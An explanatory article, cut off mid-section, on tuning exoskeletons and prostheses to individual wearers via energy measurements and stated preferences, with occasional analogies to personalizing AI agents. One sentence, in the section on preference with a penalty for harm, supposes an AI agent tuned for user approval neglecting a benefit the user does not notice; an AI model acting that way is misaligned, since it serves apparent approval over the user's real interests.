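# Learning one person's preferences from few questions: lessons from tuning exoskeletons and prostheses for personalizing AI agents

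## How a wearable robot is fitted to one person

A powered exoskeleton is worn on the body and adds force to the wearer's movements. Most research concerns walking, where a light frame sits alongside the leg and a motor turns the hip, knee or ankle at a chosen moment in each step. An exosuit uses textile belts and cables instead of a frame to pull across the joint. A powered prosthesis replaces a missing part of the limb, and its motor supplies movement that the lost muscles would have produced. These devices might help people ranging from soldiers and firefighters to older adults and people recovering from a stroke.

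Each of these devices has numerical settings that someone has to choose. An ankle exoskeleton, for example, helps the calf push the foot against the ground late in each step by applying a torque (a turning force) at about the same time. The curve of that torque over one step is called the torque profile. Timings along it are percentages of the gait cycle, which runs from one heel strike to the next of the same foot. Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, described the ankle's curve with four parameters. The values in the table are illustrative.

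| Parameter | What it fixes | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak size | The strongest torque in the step | 0.6 newton-metres per kilogram of body mass |
| Peak time | When the torque is strongest | 52% of the gait cycle |
| Rise time | How long the torque takes to climb from zero to its peak | 25% of the gait cycle |
| Fall time | How long it takes to drop back to zero | 10% of the gait cycle |

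With these values, which together are called a setting, a 70-kilogram wearer gets no help for the first 27% of the cycle. The torque then climbs to 42 newton-metres at 52% and returns to zero by 62%, before the leg swings forward.

The parameters depend on the device. For a motorized knee prosthesis, they can be the stiffness and damping that the motor imitates (Slade, Atkeson and colleagues, 2024, *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*). Clites, Shepherd and colleagues gave people with a below-knee amputation a dial that changed one parameter, the stiffness of the artificial ankle (2021, *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*). Franks and colleagues, by contrast, needed 22 parameters to assist the whole leg.

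Testing every setting is impractical, even with only four parameters. Five values for each parameter make 625 settings, which would take almost 21 hours of walking at two minutes per setting.

### Why not use the same setting for everyone?

A manufacturer could skip the search for personal settings if one setting worked well for everyone. Kim, Quinlivan and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Reducing the energy cost of walking with low assistance levels*, using an exosuit that helps the hip swing the leg forward. They tuned the suit's strength and timing separately for eight men, and each man ended up with a different profile. The personal profiles cut the energy the men spent walking by 15.2% on average, compared with wearing the suit switched off. A fixed profile, copied from the typical activity of the hip muscles, produced no statistically significant saving.

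That fixed profile was a fairly weak baseline because it came from a theory of how the hip works, not from settings that had already worked for other people. Poggensee and Collins used a better one in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*. Their common ankle setting was the average of profiles they had tuned for ten pilot participants. It saved newcomers 10% of their energy compared with wearing the exoskeleton at zero torque. After several days of practice, it saved one group of the same people 31%, and personal settings raised that group's savings to 39%. Poggensee and Collins estimate that training accounted for about half of the total benefit and customization for about a quarter. So a common setting can do quite well if it comes from good data and the wearer has learned to use it. Personal tuning then adds a real but smaller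 gain, which will be badly overestimated if the effect of training is ignored.

In a University of Michigan experiment, Ingraham and colleagues let people adjust an ankle exoskeleton by feel. Height and weight had no effect on the settings they preferred, according to the university's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*. In a separate study of eight men, Kim and colleagues found that each extra kilogram of body weight went with 0.32 newton-metres more torque at the setting where the wearer used the least energy. These results don't flatly contradict each other, because they concern different joints, and one is about preference and the other about energy use. Weight may help with a first guess at strength, but it is far from enough to choose a complete setting.

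Computer models of the body do not solve this problem either. Slade and colleagues say the main difficulty is that nobody can yet simulate the nervous system well enough, and it largely determines how a person responds to a push at the ankle.

An expert's judgment is also not a reliable substitute for the wearer's experience. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, the prosthetists, who fit artificial limbs, chose an ankle 26% stiffer than the prosthesis users did. The researchers suggest that an observer may easily see the faults of a soft ankle, such as the foot slapping the floor, but miss benefits that the user feels. They also note that there was no ground truth for deciding which choice was right.

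### Tuning by breath

The first widely used way to find a personal setting was to take measurements from the wearer's body while the device was running. This is a form of human-in-the-loop optimization, in which engineers repeatedly adjust a device while a person uses it, guided by that person's measured or stated response. Researchers have usually measured metabolic cost, the energy a person uses during an activity. A mask records how much oxygen the wearer takes in and how much carbon dioxide they breathe out, and a standard formula converts these amounts into watts. Researchers then typically subtract the value for standing still and divide by body mass.

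One session goes like this:

1. The device applies a setting, and the wearer walks on a treadmill.
2. The mask records about two minutes of breathing.
3. A computer estimates the steady energy cost towards which the readings are heading.
4. An algorithm adds that estimate to the earlier ones and picks the next setting to try.
5. The cycle repeats until the time runs out or the estimates stop moving. A separate walk then tests the winning setting.

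The third step needs some explanation, because breathing lags behind the muscles. If a new setting changes the true cost to R, the measured cost z approaches it gradually:

z(t) = R + (z₀ − R) · e^(−t/τ)

Here z₀ is the reading at the moment of the change, t is the time since then and τ is a time constant. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) used 42 seconds for τ in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*. With that value, a plain average over the first two minutes would capture only about two thirds of the change. Fitting the curve to the readings gives an estimate of R without waiting for the breathing to settle.

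Early work adjusted a single parameter of an air-powered ankle exoskeleton in 50-minute sessions. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) then tuned all four parameters of the ankle profile with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). This algorithm draws a batch of settings scattered around a current best guess, ranks them by measured energy use, moves the guess towards the better ones and reshapes the scatter before drawing again. Since the update depends on the ranking, a moderate measurement error affects it only if it changes the order. The tuned assistance cut metabolic energy use by 24% compared with wearing the exoskeleton with no torque. Ding and colleagues give the average optimization time as 83 minutes.

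Ding and colleagues wanted a faster method. Their exosuit pulled the thigh backwards with a cable to help the hip extend. They fixed the peak force at 30% of body weight and fixed when the pull began, which left two parameters to tune, when the force peaked and when it ended. Each of the eight participants first walked with six preset combinations. The computer used the results to build a Gaussian process, a probability model over smooth functions that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty for untried settings. It then chose 14 more settings one at a time, each time taking the one with the largest expected improvement over the best so far. A setting's expected improvement can be large because the model predicts a good result there or because the prediction is uncertain. This general approach is called Bayesian optimization.

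The estimates settled after 21.4 minutes on average, and in a separate five-minute walk the chosen settings cut metabolic cost by 17.4% compared with walking in ordinary trousers. The settling time is not directly comparable with that of Zhang's group, because Ding's team searched two parameters instead of four and calculated it afterwards from sessions with 40 minutes of trials.

The 17.4% also can't be credited to personalization alone, because the comparison was with no exosuit and so the figure combines the value of the device with the value of tuning it. The evidence for individual differences comes from the fitted energy maps, which suggested that one participant's best timing would probably suit another poorly. That is decent evidence, but three of the eight participants finished at the same setting, with both timings as late as the permitted range allowed. Their true optimum may have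 been outside that range.

### Why breath is a slow teacher

Two minutes per setting is a compromise between speed and accuracy. Ding and colleagues cite an average error of about 4% for two-minute estimates, which is tolerable for testing whether an exosuit helps at all but makes it hard to compare two good settings that differ by only a few per cent. Kim (2017) had already identified long measurement times and weak signals as the main problems with metabolic cost in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*.

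The wearer also gets tired during fitting, which changes the energy use being measured. Ding's study included 61 minutes of walking. One participant reported fatigue and used 32.4% more energy to walk without the exosuit at the end of the day than at the start, so the team left him out of the energy analysis. The participants were healthy men. A patient who can walk for only ten minutes on a treadmill would need the session split into many short ones.

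Tuning takes longer when there are more parameters. Franks and colleagues tuned each joint separately, then the whole leg, and finally the joints in pairs. Assisting the whole leg halved the metabolic energy used in walking, compared with wearing the device without assistance. Each of the four participants spent at least 50 hours in experiments. All four were co-authors, because nobody else could spare that much time.

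Some groups still aim to reduce the wearer's energy use but have looked for a faster way to measure it. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) lists attempts to estimate energy use from a simulation of the wearer's muscles or from sensors light enough for everyday walking. A faster measure shortens the session but still covers only energy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, observe that balance and comfort also affect how it feels to wear a device, and that no single bodily measure captures all of these. The setting that uses the least energy may therefore not be the one the wearer likes best.

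### Asking the wearer

An alternative to tuning a device by bodily measurements is to ask users what they prefer. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) distinguishes explicit objectives, which an instrument can measure, from implicit ones, which exist only in the user's judgement. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) used preferences to tune four parameters of an ankle exoskeleton, partly because tuning to a bodily measurement takes many resources and usually serves only one objective.

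A query is one request for feedback, together with the trial of the device that it requires. In a pairwise comparison, the wearer walks with one setting, then with another, and says which was better. Slade and colleagues note that people are far more consistent when they compare two recent experiences than when they give absolute scores. A wearer who rates settings out of ten, for example, may mean something different by "seven" after half an hour of walking.

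Wearers can also adjust the controls themselves instead of answering questions, which is called self-tuning. In the Michigan experiment, people new to exoskeletons moved a finger over a blank touch screen that controlled the size and timing of the torque, without knowing what either direction did. On average, they settled on a preferred setting in about one minute and 45 seconds. This works well with two parameters, but a touch screen has no obvious place for the ankle profile's other two, let alone for 22 parameters.

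To choose a setting from the wearer's answers, an algorithm needs to estimate how much the wearer likes each possible setting. Researchers call this the utility, an unobserved number that a model assigns to every setting, with higher numbers for settings the person likes more. The algorithm infers utilities from comparisons, assuming that a person usually picks the setting with the higher utility.

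The wearer's answers are noisy. When two settings feel almost alike, the choice between them is nearly random, and the same person may reverse it five minutes later. Attention wanders, and the memory of the first setting fades while the wearer tries the second. A walking person also cannot return to the exact state they were in a minute ago. Liu and colleagues contrast this with simulated robots, which an experimenter can reset so that both options start from the same state.

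A comparison also gives little information, even when the answer is correct. It has two possible outcomes, so ten correct answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. Picking out one of the 625 ankle settings could therefore take ten correct answers if the algorithm assumed nothing about how the settings relate to one another. Real answers include mistakes, and each answer requires the wearer to walk two stretches. The task is feasible because neighbouring settings tend to feel similar, so an answer about one pair also gives information about many others.

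An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, faces a similar problem when it adapts to its user. It may have to decide how much detail to put in a report, or how often to ask permission before acting. The average user's preference can be wrong for a particular user, and no instrument measures how well a choice suits that person. The agent can ask, but each question takes up some of the attention the agent was supposed to save, and the answer may be different tomorrow.

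## Choosing the target: body measurements or stated preference

Asking the wearer makes sense if the aim is a device the wearer likes. An engineer could instead tune the device to a body measurement, such as how much energy the wearer uses, or combine the measurement with the wearer's preference. The choice matters when the measurement and the preference lead to different settings.

### What each target has going for it

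A body measurement does not depend on what the wearer notices or remembers, so it can capture a benefit that matters over a long day but is hard to feel in a short trial. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, older adults walked 7.8% faster with tuned exoskeletons than with the same exoskeletons producing no torque, and they used 19.2% less energy even at the higher speed. Compared with walking in normal shoes, they were 3.6% faster and used 12.7% less energy, but neither difference was statistically significant, so it is less clear that they were better off than without the device.

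This approach has worked less well for people with a below-knee amputation. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021) tuned a motorized ankle to reduce five people's energy use, trying several ways of controlling the motor. Each of the eight experiments ended with a separate walk that compared the tuned setting with a generic one. People used less energy with the tuned setting in three experiments and more in five, ranging from 3.5% less to 9.1% more. Each result comes from one person, so a difference of a few per cent may be measurement error, but no experiment showed the large savings reported in exoskeleton studies.

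The best evidence for preference also comes from prosthesis users. After seven people had chosen an ankle stiffness with a dial, Clites and colleagues measured 25 features of their walking at that stiffness and at values up to 30% softer and stiffer. Only one feature, how closely the artificial ankle's movement matched the other ankle's, was at its best near the preferred stiffness. Uneven walking is linked to knee osteoarthritis in people with amputations, so this match could matter for their health. The participants also chose to walk more slowly when the ankle was softer than they liked, and the preferred stiffness had no apparent harmful effects. Choosing a stiffness with the dial took minutes, whereas finding the closest match by measurement would require motion-capture cameras. One result among 25 features is preliminary evidence, even though the team corrected for the number of tests,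 but it lends some support to *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, which describes user experience as a comprehensive metric of assistance.

The case for combining the two targets is strongest in rehabilitation. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, point out that patients abandon many assistive devices, which is a reason to take their preferences seriously. But a badly tuned device can make a patient's walking worse, and tuning by preference alone doesn't rule that out.

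### Preference and energy use in the same walkers

*Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (Young, Foss and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people prefer the settings that save them energy. Ten healthy young adults walked in a hip exoskeleton powered by compressed air. It could assist flexion, which swings the thigh forward, or extension, which drives it back. The team tried four timings of each, plus a condition with the power off, in random order. Each condition lasted ten minutes, and the team calculated energy use from the last three minutes. The walkers also indicated with a nod whether they preferred each condition to the previous one.

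The best extension timing cut average energy use by 8.4% compared with the unpowered exoskeleton, and the best flexion timing cut it by 6.1%. Preference had no detectable relationship with energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten walkers preferred flexion assistance, although extension assistance tended to save more energy.

Six walkers used less energy with their best extension timing than with their best flexion timing, and four used less with flexion. At least five people therefore preferred the type of assistance that made them use more energy. However, energy use at the two best timings never differed by more than about 11%, so nobody gave up a very large energy saving.

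Young and colleagues concluded that preference is a poor guide to the most energy-efficient timing. That seems right for this device, but the experiment was a fairly weak test of whether preference is related to energy use at all. Each person made only eight comparisons, each between a condition and one that had ended minutes earlier. Walkers tended to prefer the powered conditions to the unpowered one, and they usually used less energy in the powered conditions. They may have liked feeling helped without being able to sense the energy saving.

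### How large a saving can a wearer feel?

Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, measured this ability directly. Ten healthy adults walked in ankle exoskeletons that changed their setting every two minutes, while a mask recorded their breathing. After each change, they gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to say whether they were working harder than before. The researchers varied the timing, strength and duration of the push at random, so that participants could not just assume a stronger push meant easier walking. Most participants gave 100 answers over three or four days.

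The researchers then estimated each person's just-noticeable difference, the change in metabolic cost that the person could detect with 75% accuracy. They did this by fitting a logistic curve to the answers:

P(x) = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + e^(−βx))

Here x is the percentage difference in metabolic cost between two trials, and P(x) is the probability that the person correctly says which trial took more effort. The curve starts at 50% when there is no difference and rises towards 98%, because the model assumes that people give the wrong answer 2% of the time even when the difference is obvious (the lapse rate). The steepness β is larger for more sensitive people. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the value of x at which P(x) = 0.75, which gives β = 1.155 / JND.

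The average just-noticeable difference was 22.7%. By comparison, the exoskeleton studies that the researchers reviewed had reduced metabolic cost by an average of 9.6%. For someone with the average threshold, β is 1.155 / 22.7, or about 0.051. The chance of correctly perceiving a 9.6% saving is then:

P(9.6) = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + e^(−0.051 × 9.6)) ≈ 0.61

The same calculation gives very different results for the most and least sensitive participants.

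| Wearer | Just-noticeable difference | Chance of perceiving a 9.6% saving correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive participant | 6.4% | 84% |
| Someone with the average threshold | 22.7% | 61% |
| Least sensitive participant | 69.9% | 54% |

An answer that is right 61% of the time is only a little better than a coin toss. If the answers were independent, it would take about 50 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Most preference experiments would use all their questions just to establish that one setting saves a typical amount of energy compared with another. Two reasonably good settings usually differ by less than this amount.

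Three of the ten participants had thresholds below 9.6%, so some people probably can feel a typical saving. The researchers found no way to identify them in advance, because neither exercise habits nor body mass index was significantly related to sensitivity.

The exact average is uncertain. Participants gave only about a third as many answers as are usually recommended for this kind of curve, and the exoskeleton could not change metabolic cost enough to estimate the highest thresholds precisely. The estimate of 69.9% is near the top of the model's allowed range of 0% to 70%, so it mostly means that this person was very insensitive to changes in metabolic cost. Extending the range to 80% raised the group average only slightly, to 23.2%.

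The experiment also tested only conscious judgements of short walks. Medrano and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adjusted the way they walked to save around 5% of their energy, well below the threshold for noticing. Their bodies were evidently responding to a saving they could not report. In principle, such savings could influence which setting a person likes, but the hip experiment gives no sign that they do.

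### Putting a price on assistance

Energy use is only one part of wearing an exoskeleton, which is also heavy, noisy and sometimes uncomfortable. Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, looked for a single number that would cover all of this. They had 16 people walk up a steep treadmill and, every two minutes, bid in an auction by naming the price at which they would walk for another two. The lowest bidder walked and was paid the second-lowest bid, while anyone who lost rested without pay.

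This arrangement, called a Vickrey auction, gives people a reason to ask for their true price. Asking for more won't increase the payment if they win, but might lose them a payment they would have been happy with, and asking for less might leave them walking for too little. The other bidders were computer programs, although the researchers told participants that they were bidding against people in other places.

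Participants wanted more money to walk as they tired, and the researchers compared the total price of walking under different conditions. A positive value in the table means people wanted less money to walk.

| Comparison | Participants | Change in value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered exoskeleton against normal shoes | 16 | +5.8% | +$3.40 |
| Unpowered exoskeleton against normal shoes | 10 | −31.8% | −$18.60 |
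| Powered exoskeleton against unpowered | 10 | +33.8% | +$19.80 |

Wearers valued the assistance highly, but the burden of wearing the device offset most of that value. The overall gain of 5.8% was not statistically significant. Results also differed widely between people. Nine participants had gains, and four had losses, that were larger than day-to-day variation in their prices could explain.

This suggests that wearers can feel what an exoskeleton does for them. They may be poor at judging their energy use and still notice that the device makes a hill easier. The researchers did not test how closely the prices followed energy use, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the value came from saving energy. They also used the manufacturer's standard assistance for everyone, so we don't know whether personal settings would have helped the four people who lost out.

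Price is an attractive target because it puts benefits and drawbacks on the same scale, but it would be far too slow for tuning, since a session took about an hour for a single condition. It is more useful for checking whether a tuned device is worth wearing.

### Preference with a penalty for harm

Choe and colleagues studied the conflict in nine people who had long-term weakness on one side of the body after a stroke. They used a neuroprosthesis, which stimulates the leg muscles with small electric currents, and varied the strength and start time of the stimulation to the calf. Each patient tried 25 settings for 30 seconds each, with unassisted walking in between. Patients compared each setting with the one before, judging separately which felt safer, which was more comfortable and which gave better assistance.

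The team also asked the same questions of 36 clinicians, who had not been present and compared videos of the patients side by side. Most judged more than one patient, giving 96 sets of answers. Cameras and force plates provided 20 measurements of each patient's gait. The researchers used Gaussian processes to estimate how preference and each measurement varied across the settings.

The best settings for gait were often far from the best settings for preference. One gait measurement was propulsive impulse, which is how much the weak leg pushes the body forward during a step. Compared with unassisted walking, it typically rose by 0.068 newton-seconds per kilogram at the setting that was best for it, fell by 0.030 at the setting the patient preferred, and did not change at the setting the clinicians preferred. The setting with the best propulsive impulse typically had a preference score slightly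 below the patient's average across all settings, so patients would have liked a randomly chosen setting about as much.

Some of this conflict may be noise. Each setting appeared in only about two comparisons per patient, so the estimated favourite could easily be wrong. An error in either map would tend to make the two look less compatible than they are.

The team's solution was to maximize preference while penalizing settings that make gait worse. The score for a setting a is:

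S(a) = P(a) + α · Σⱼ (|wⱼ| / σⱼ) · min(Mⱼ(a), 0)

P(a) is the person's estimated preference. Mⱼ(a) is the estimated change in gait measurement j compared with unassisted walking, and is positive for improvements. min(Mⱼ(a), 0) equals the change if it is harmful and zero otherwise. Dividing by σⱼ, the measurement's normal variation during unassisted walking, puts the measurements on a common scale. The weight wⱼ reflects how much measurement j contributes to a formula that approximates the person's preferences from their gait, and α sets the overall strength of the penalty.

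Suppose there is only one measurement, with a weight of 0.5, and α is 3.2. The preference scores and gait changes below are made up.

| Setting | Preference | Change in gait, divided by σ | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | +1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The formula selects setting B. Setting A is the favourite, but it is not selected because it makes gait worse. Setting C improves gait the most, but the formula gives no credit for that.

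The researchers tested the method on the patients' answers about assistance, with α at about 3.2. They scaled preference scores so that 0 was the patient's average and 1 was their favourite setting. When the formula included one gait measurement, the compromise typically scored as high as the favourite, with a median of 1.00. With ten measurements, the median fell to 0.55, because settings that avoided one kind of harm often caused another. Settings chosen purely for gait would have scored lower in both cases, with medians of −0.40 and −0.12.

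The compromise also gave up some of the possible improvement in gait. On a scale where 0 means no change from unassisted walking and 1 is the best achievable result, the lower quartile (the value that a quarter of results fall at or below) was 0.05 with one measurement and −0.01 with ten. Following preference alone gave lower quartiles of −0.62 and −0.43. The penalty therefore reduces harm but does not rule it out.

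A more serious weakness is that the method chooses to protect the measurements that best explain the patient's preferences, and gives those the largest weights. A medically important measurement could go unprotected if it has little to do with what the patient likes, much as an AI agent tuned for approval could neglect a benefit its user does not notice. A clinician could fix this by choosing the measurements and weights separately from the patient's preferences.

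All of these results come from models of data the team had already collected. No patient has yet walked with a compromise setting to test whether they like it or whether it improves their gait.

Other researchers have combined body measurements and stated preference differently. *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025) adds scores for muscle activity, discomfort and preference into one total for a device that supports the back during lifting. Low assistance scored best on discomfort for every load, but the level that scored best on the total rose as the load got heavier. Adding scores is simple, but a setting that people like very much can win despite doing some harm. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) keeps preference as the target and uses sensor readings to help estimate it from fewer comparisons. The more the readings help predict the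 person's answers, the more the method relies on them. So far, it has been tested in practice on a vehicle's suspension, not on a wearable device.

### Four explanations for a gap

When someone prefers a setting that looks worse on a body measurement, there are at least four possible explanations. The person may be unable to feel the benefit, may care more about something else, or may not have adapted to the device yet, or the measurement may be wrong. More than one explanation can be true at once, and different explanations favour different targets.

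**The wearer cannot feel the benefit.** If so, preference should follow the benefit only when differences are large. The best evidence is the threshold experiment, because its participants answered questions about exertion, not about what they liked. The explanation also fits the hip experiment, where preference did not follow energy use when the timings were similar and the differences in energy use were small. If this explanation is right, a body measurement is the better target, as long as the benefit is worth having. A postal worker who walks all day might be glad of a 10% energy saving that they could not detect in two minutes.

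Nine of ten people preferred flexion assistance, which an inability to feel energy use would not explain. If they had been choosing at random, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. They probably valued something else about the assistance. Young and colleagues suggest comfort or stability, but they did not ask people for their reasons, so this remains a guess.

Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether people give the same answer again, and by asking separately about comfort, safety and effort. *An integrated multi-variable optimization approach to tailor ankle-foot orthosis stiffness* surveyed physiotherapists and people with cerebral palsy about what mattered most in a leg brace. All the users put balance among their top three priorities, but only five of the ten physiotherapists did. Nine physiotherapists prioritized how the joints moved, compared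 with three users. Taking these large differences into account changed the recommended stiffness for only one person, for whom the two options were almost equally good. It is therefore worth checking whether a disagreement affects the setting before trying to resolve it.

If the wearer does value something else, stated preference is usually the better target, since they have to live with the device. The main exception is when their favourite setting might injure them or slow their recovery. Then it makes sense to optimize preference within limits set by body measurements.

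**The wearer has not adapted yet.** In this case, the gap should shrink with practice. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* describes a prosthesis user who asked for large changes to a powered leg during tuning but preferred the original walking controller in a later blind comparison. The researchers attributed this to the user's long experience with the original and too little time with the new one. The University of Michigan also reported that first-time exoskeleton users' preferences changed as they gained experience.

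More time does not always help, though. Welker and colleagues gave one participant ten minutes with each setting instead of two, and the participant still used 7.2% more energy with the tuned prosthesis than with the generic one. This was only one person, and adaptation could take far longer than ten minutes. If a wearer is still adapting, neither their preference nor their energy use is a reliable target yet, so it makes sense to let them practise and then measure both again.

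**The measurement is wrong.** In the simplest case, noise makes two equally good settings look different. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, had 11 people tune a hip exoskeleton by feel, which cut their energy use by 16.6% compared with zero torque. The team then moved each of the four timings earlier or later by up to 8% of the stride, and none of these changes significantly affected energy use. Clites and colleagues also found that energy use hardly varied with ankle stiffness. When energy use varies this little, people lose little by ignoring it, and preference can decide between the settings.

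A measurement can also be accurate but fail to capture what matters. *Gait quality in prosthesis users is reflected by force-based metrics* relied on the work and power of a prosthetic ankle because its clinical score could not distinguish tuned from untuned settings. The paper acknowledges that these measurements may not reflect a true clinical improvement. Repeating a measurement would expose noise, but detecting this second problem requires comparing the measurement with an outcome that people care about, such as how far they can walk or how often they fall. Until someone has made that comparison, there is little reason to favor the measurement over the wearer's stated preference when the two disagree.

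Stated preferences can be wrong in the same ways. Welker and colleagues adjusted the prosthesis for two participants by talking to them as they walked. The resulting settings used 14% and 6% more energy than the generic ones. That might have been acceptable if the participants liked the settings, but one of them, who did not know which setting he was trying, said that his own choice had "definitely not enough push-off" and that the setting tuned for energy had the perfect amount. In another experiment, the team used an algorithm to optimize a participant's reported comfort, and in the final test the participant liked the optimized setting least. In these cases the stated preference did not predict what the same person would prefer later, so the problem may be how the researchers collected it.

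## Choosing the question to put to the user

To learn a wearer's preferences, researchers can ask them to compare two settings or rate one, or let them suggest changes or adjust the controls themselves. These methods need different amounts of walking and go wrong in different ways, so the choice affects how much researchers can learn before the wearer gets tired.

| Form of feedback | What the wearer does | What it offers | Main drawback |
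|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Tries two settings and picks the better one | An easy question with a clear answer | Answers are close to random when the settings feel alike |
| Comparison with "no preference" | Picks one or reports a tie | Less guessing | A tie can have more than one meaning |
| Ordered categories | Calls each setting acceptable or unacceptable, for example | Shows whether a setting is good enough | Cannot rank settings in the same category |
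| Numerical rating | Gives each setting a score | Shows how much better one setting is than another | The meaning of a score can shift during the session |
| Coactive feedback | Suggests a change, such as a later push | Gives the search a direction | The wearer has not yet felt the suggested setting |
| Self-tuning | Moves the controls until satisfied | Produces a finished setting without an algorithm | The wearer may search only a small area |

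### Comparisons and ties

A forced choice between two settings always produces an answer, even when the wearer feels no difference. Some of these answers reflect a faint but real preference and others are guesses, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

Letting people answer "no preference" spares them some guessing. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, five people each compared 20 pairs of settings to tune six parameters of a hip exoskeleton. When someone had no preference, the algorithm recorded one vote for each setting, which indicates that the two are about equally good. The algorithm can then usually move on to a different pair. A model can also treat a tie as a third answer with its own probability.

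A wearer who reports a tie may have felt no difference between the two settings, or may have felt one and liked both equally. For example, if someone's favourite time for the ankle push is 52% of the gait cycle, pushes at 48% and 56% might feel quite different and still be equally good. In that case the best setting probably lies between them, whereas a tie from a wearer who felt no difference gives very little information about where to look. Asking "could you feel a difference?" after each tie would separate the two cases without any extra walking.

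A researcher can also cut the walking needed by almost half by asking the wearer to compare each new setting with the one just before it. Twenty comparisons then take 21 walks, instead of the 40 needed with a new pair of settings for each comparison. At 20 seconds per walk, that is 7 minutes instead of about 13.

Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, used this kind of chain with nine healthy adults, who tried an ankle exoskeleton, an elbow exoskeleton or both. Order matters in a chain because people may favour the setting they felt most recently. The elbow sessions therefore ended by repeating the first setting, so that every setting was once the newer of a pair and once the older.

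### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Many researchers use comparisons because they think, as Slade and colleagues do, that people compare settings more consistently than they rate them. This is plausible, but the evidence from exoskeletons is fairly indirect.

Some of the evidence shows that people can be consistent without ratings. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (Arens, Quirk and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices and found that each person's preferred settings were consistent. Schäfer and colleagues cite the University of Michigan experiment as evidence that people can repeatedly find their preferred setting by moving the controls themselves. Neither result shows that the same people would have been less consistent giving ratings.

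Baek and colleagues collected both kinds of answer. After each setting, the wearer rated it unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and then compared it with the previous one, with ties allowed. If wearers preferred the setting they had put in the lower category, they repeated both the rating of the current setting and the comparison until the answers agreed. This can catch slips with little extra effort. But the team analysed only the final answers, so we can't tell from the data whether the original ratings or the original comparisons were wrong more often.

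They converted the ratings into comparisons by assuming that the wearer preferred any acceptable setting to any ambiguous one, and any ambiguous setting to any unacceptable one. The comparisons generated from each rating had a combined weight of 0.5, against 1 for a direct comparison. They chose this lower weight when designing the model and did not base it on a measurement of how reliable the ratings were.

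Ratings should carry limited weight because one mistaken rating can affect many comparisons. Suppose a wearer tries ten settings and rates three unacceptable, three ambiguous and four acceptable. These ratings imply an order for 33 pairs of settings, while comparing each setting with the previous one covers only nine pairs. But the 33 orderings are not independent. If one of the four settings rated acceptable is actually bad, that single mistake places it above six others.

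Ratings could be less reliable than comparisons and still give an algorithm more information per minute of walking. To test this fairly, researchers could have the same people rate and compare the same settings on separate occasions, with equal walking time for each method. They could then check which answers better predicted those people's later choices.

Ratings also provide information that comparisons cannot. A wearer might consistently choose the better of two settings and not want to use either. In the ankle study, Baek and colleagues asked whether the assistance was acceptable for continued walking, which would reveal this problem. Numerical scores are useful for combining preference with other measurements. Dal Prete, Ofori and colleagues (2025), who developed the combined score for back support during lifting, had 12 people rate their discomfort and say whether their preference was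 light or strong. The combined total is only meaningful if a one-point difference means roughly the same thing throughout the scale, and a tired person may find it hard to rate that consistently.

A chain of comparisons with one category question after each setting seems a sensible default. The category question adds a few seconds and no extra walking.

### Suggestions from the wearer

In coactive feedback, the wearer suggests an improvement, such as a later push. The algorithm can record this as a comparison in which the later setting beats the one the wearer has just felt. The suggestion gives the search a direction without the walk that a normal comparison would need.

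The wearer's suggestion is a prediction, though, and it may be wrong. One of Welker's participants later found his own choice too weak. A suggestion can also be ambiguous, since "more push" could mean a stronger peak, a longer push or a push at a better moment. So it is safer to give a suggestion less weight than a direct comparison until the wearer has tried the suggested setting.

A user can also correct an algorithm's proposal before trying it. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) simulated this for a back exosuit. The software calculated how much each parameter had contributed to the algorithm's choice of the next setting, and how much of that contribution came from exploring uncertain settings. The user could then accept the proposal or replace it. Simulated teams of user and algorithm got closer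 to the best settings when the user had these explanations. Well-chosen corrections helped the algorithm in this simulation, but real wearers may not know which corrections to make.

### Handing over the controls

In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, 11 healthy adults who had never used a hip exoskeleton tuned one by feel. The device helped the hip drive the thigh back and then swing it forward. Participants controlled four timings: when the torque in each direction began and when it peaked. The peak torque stayed at 12 newton-metres in both directions.

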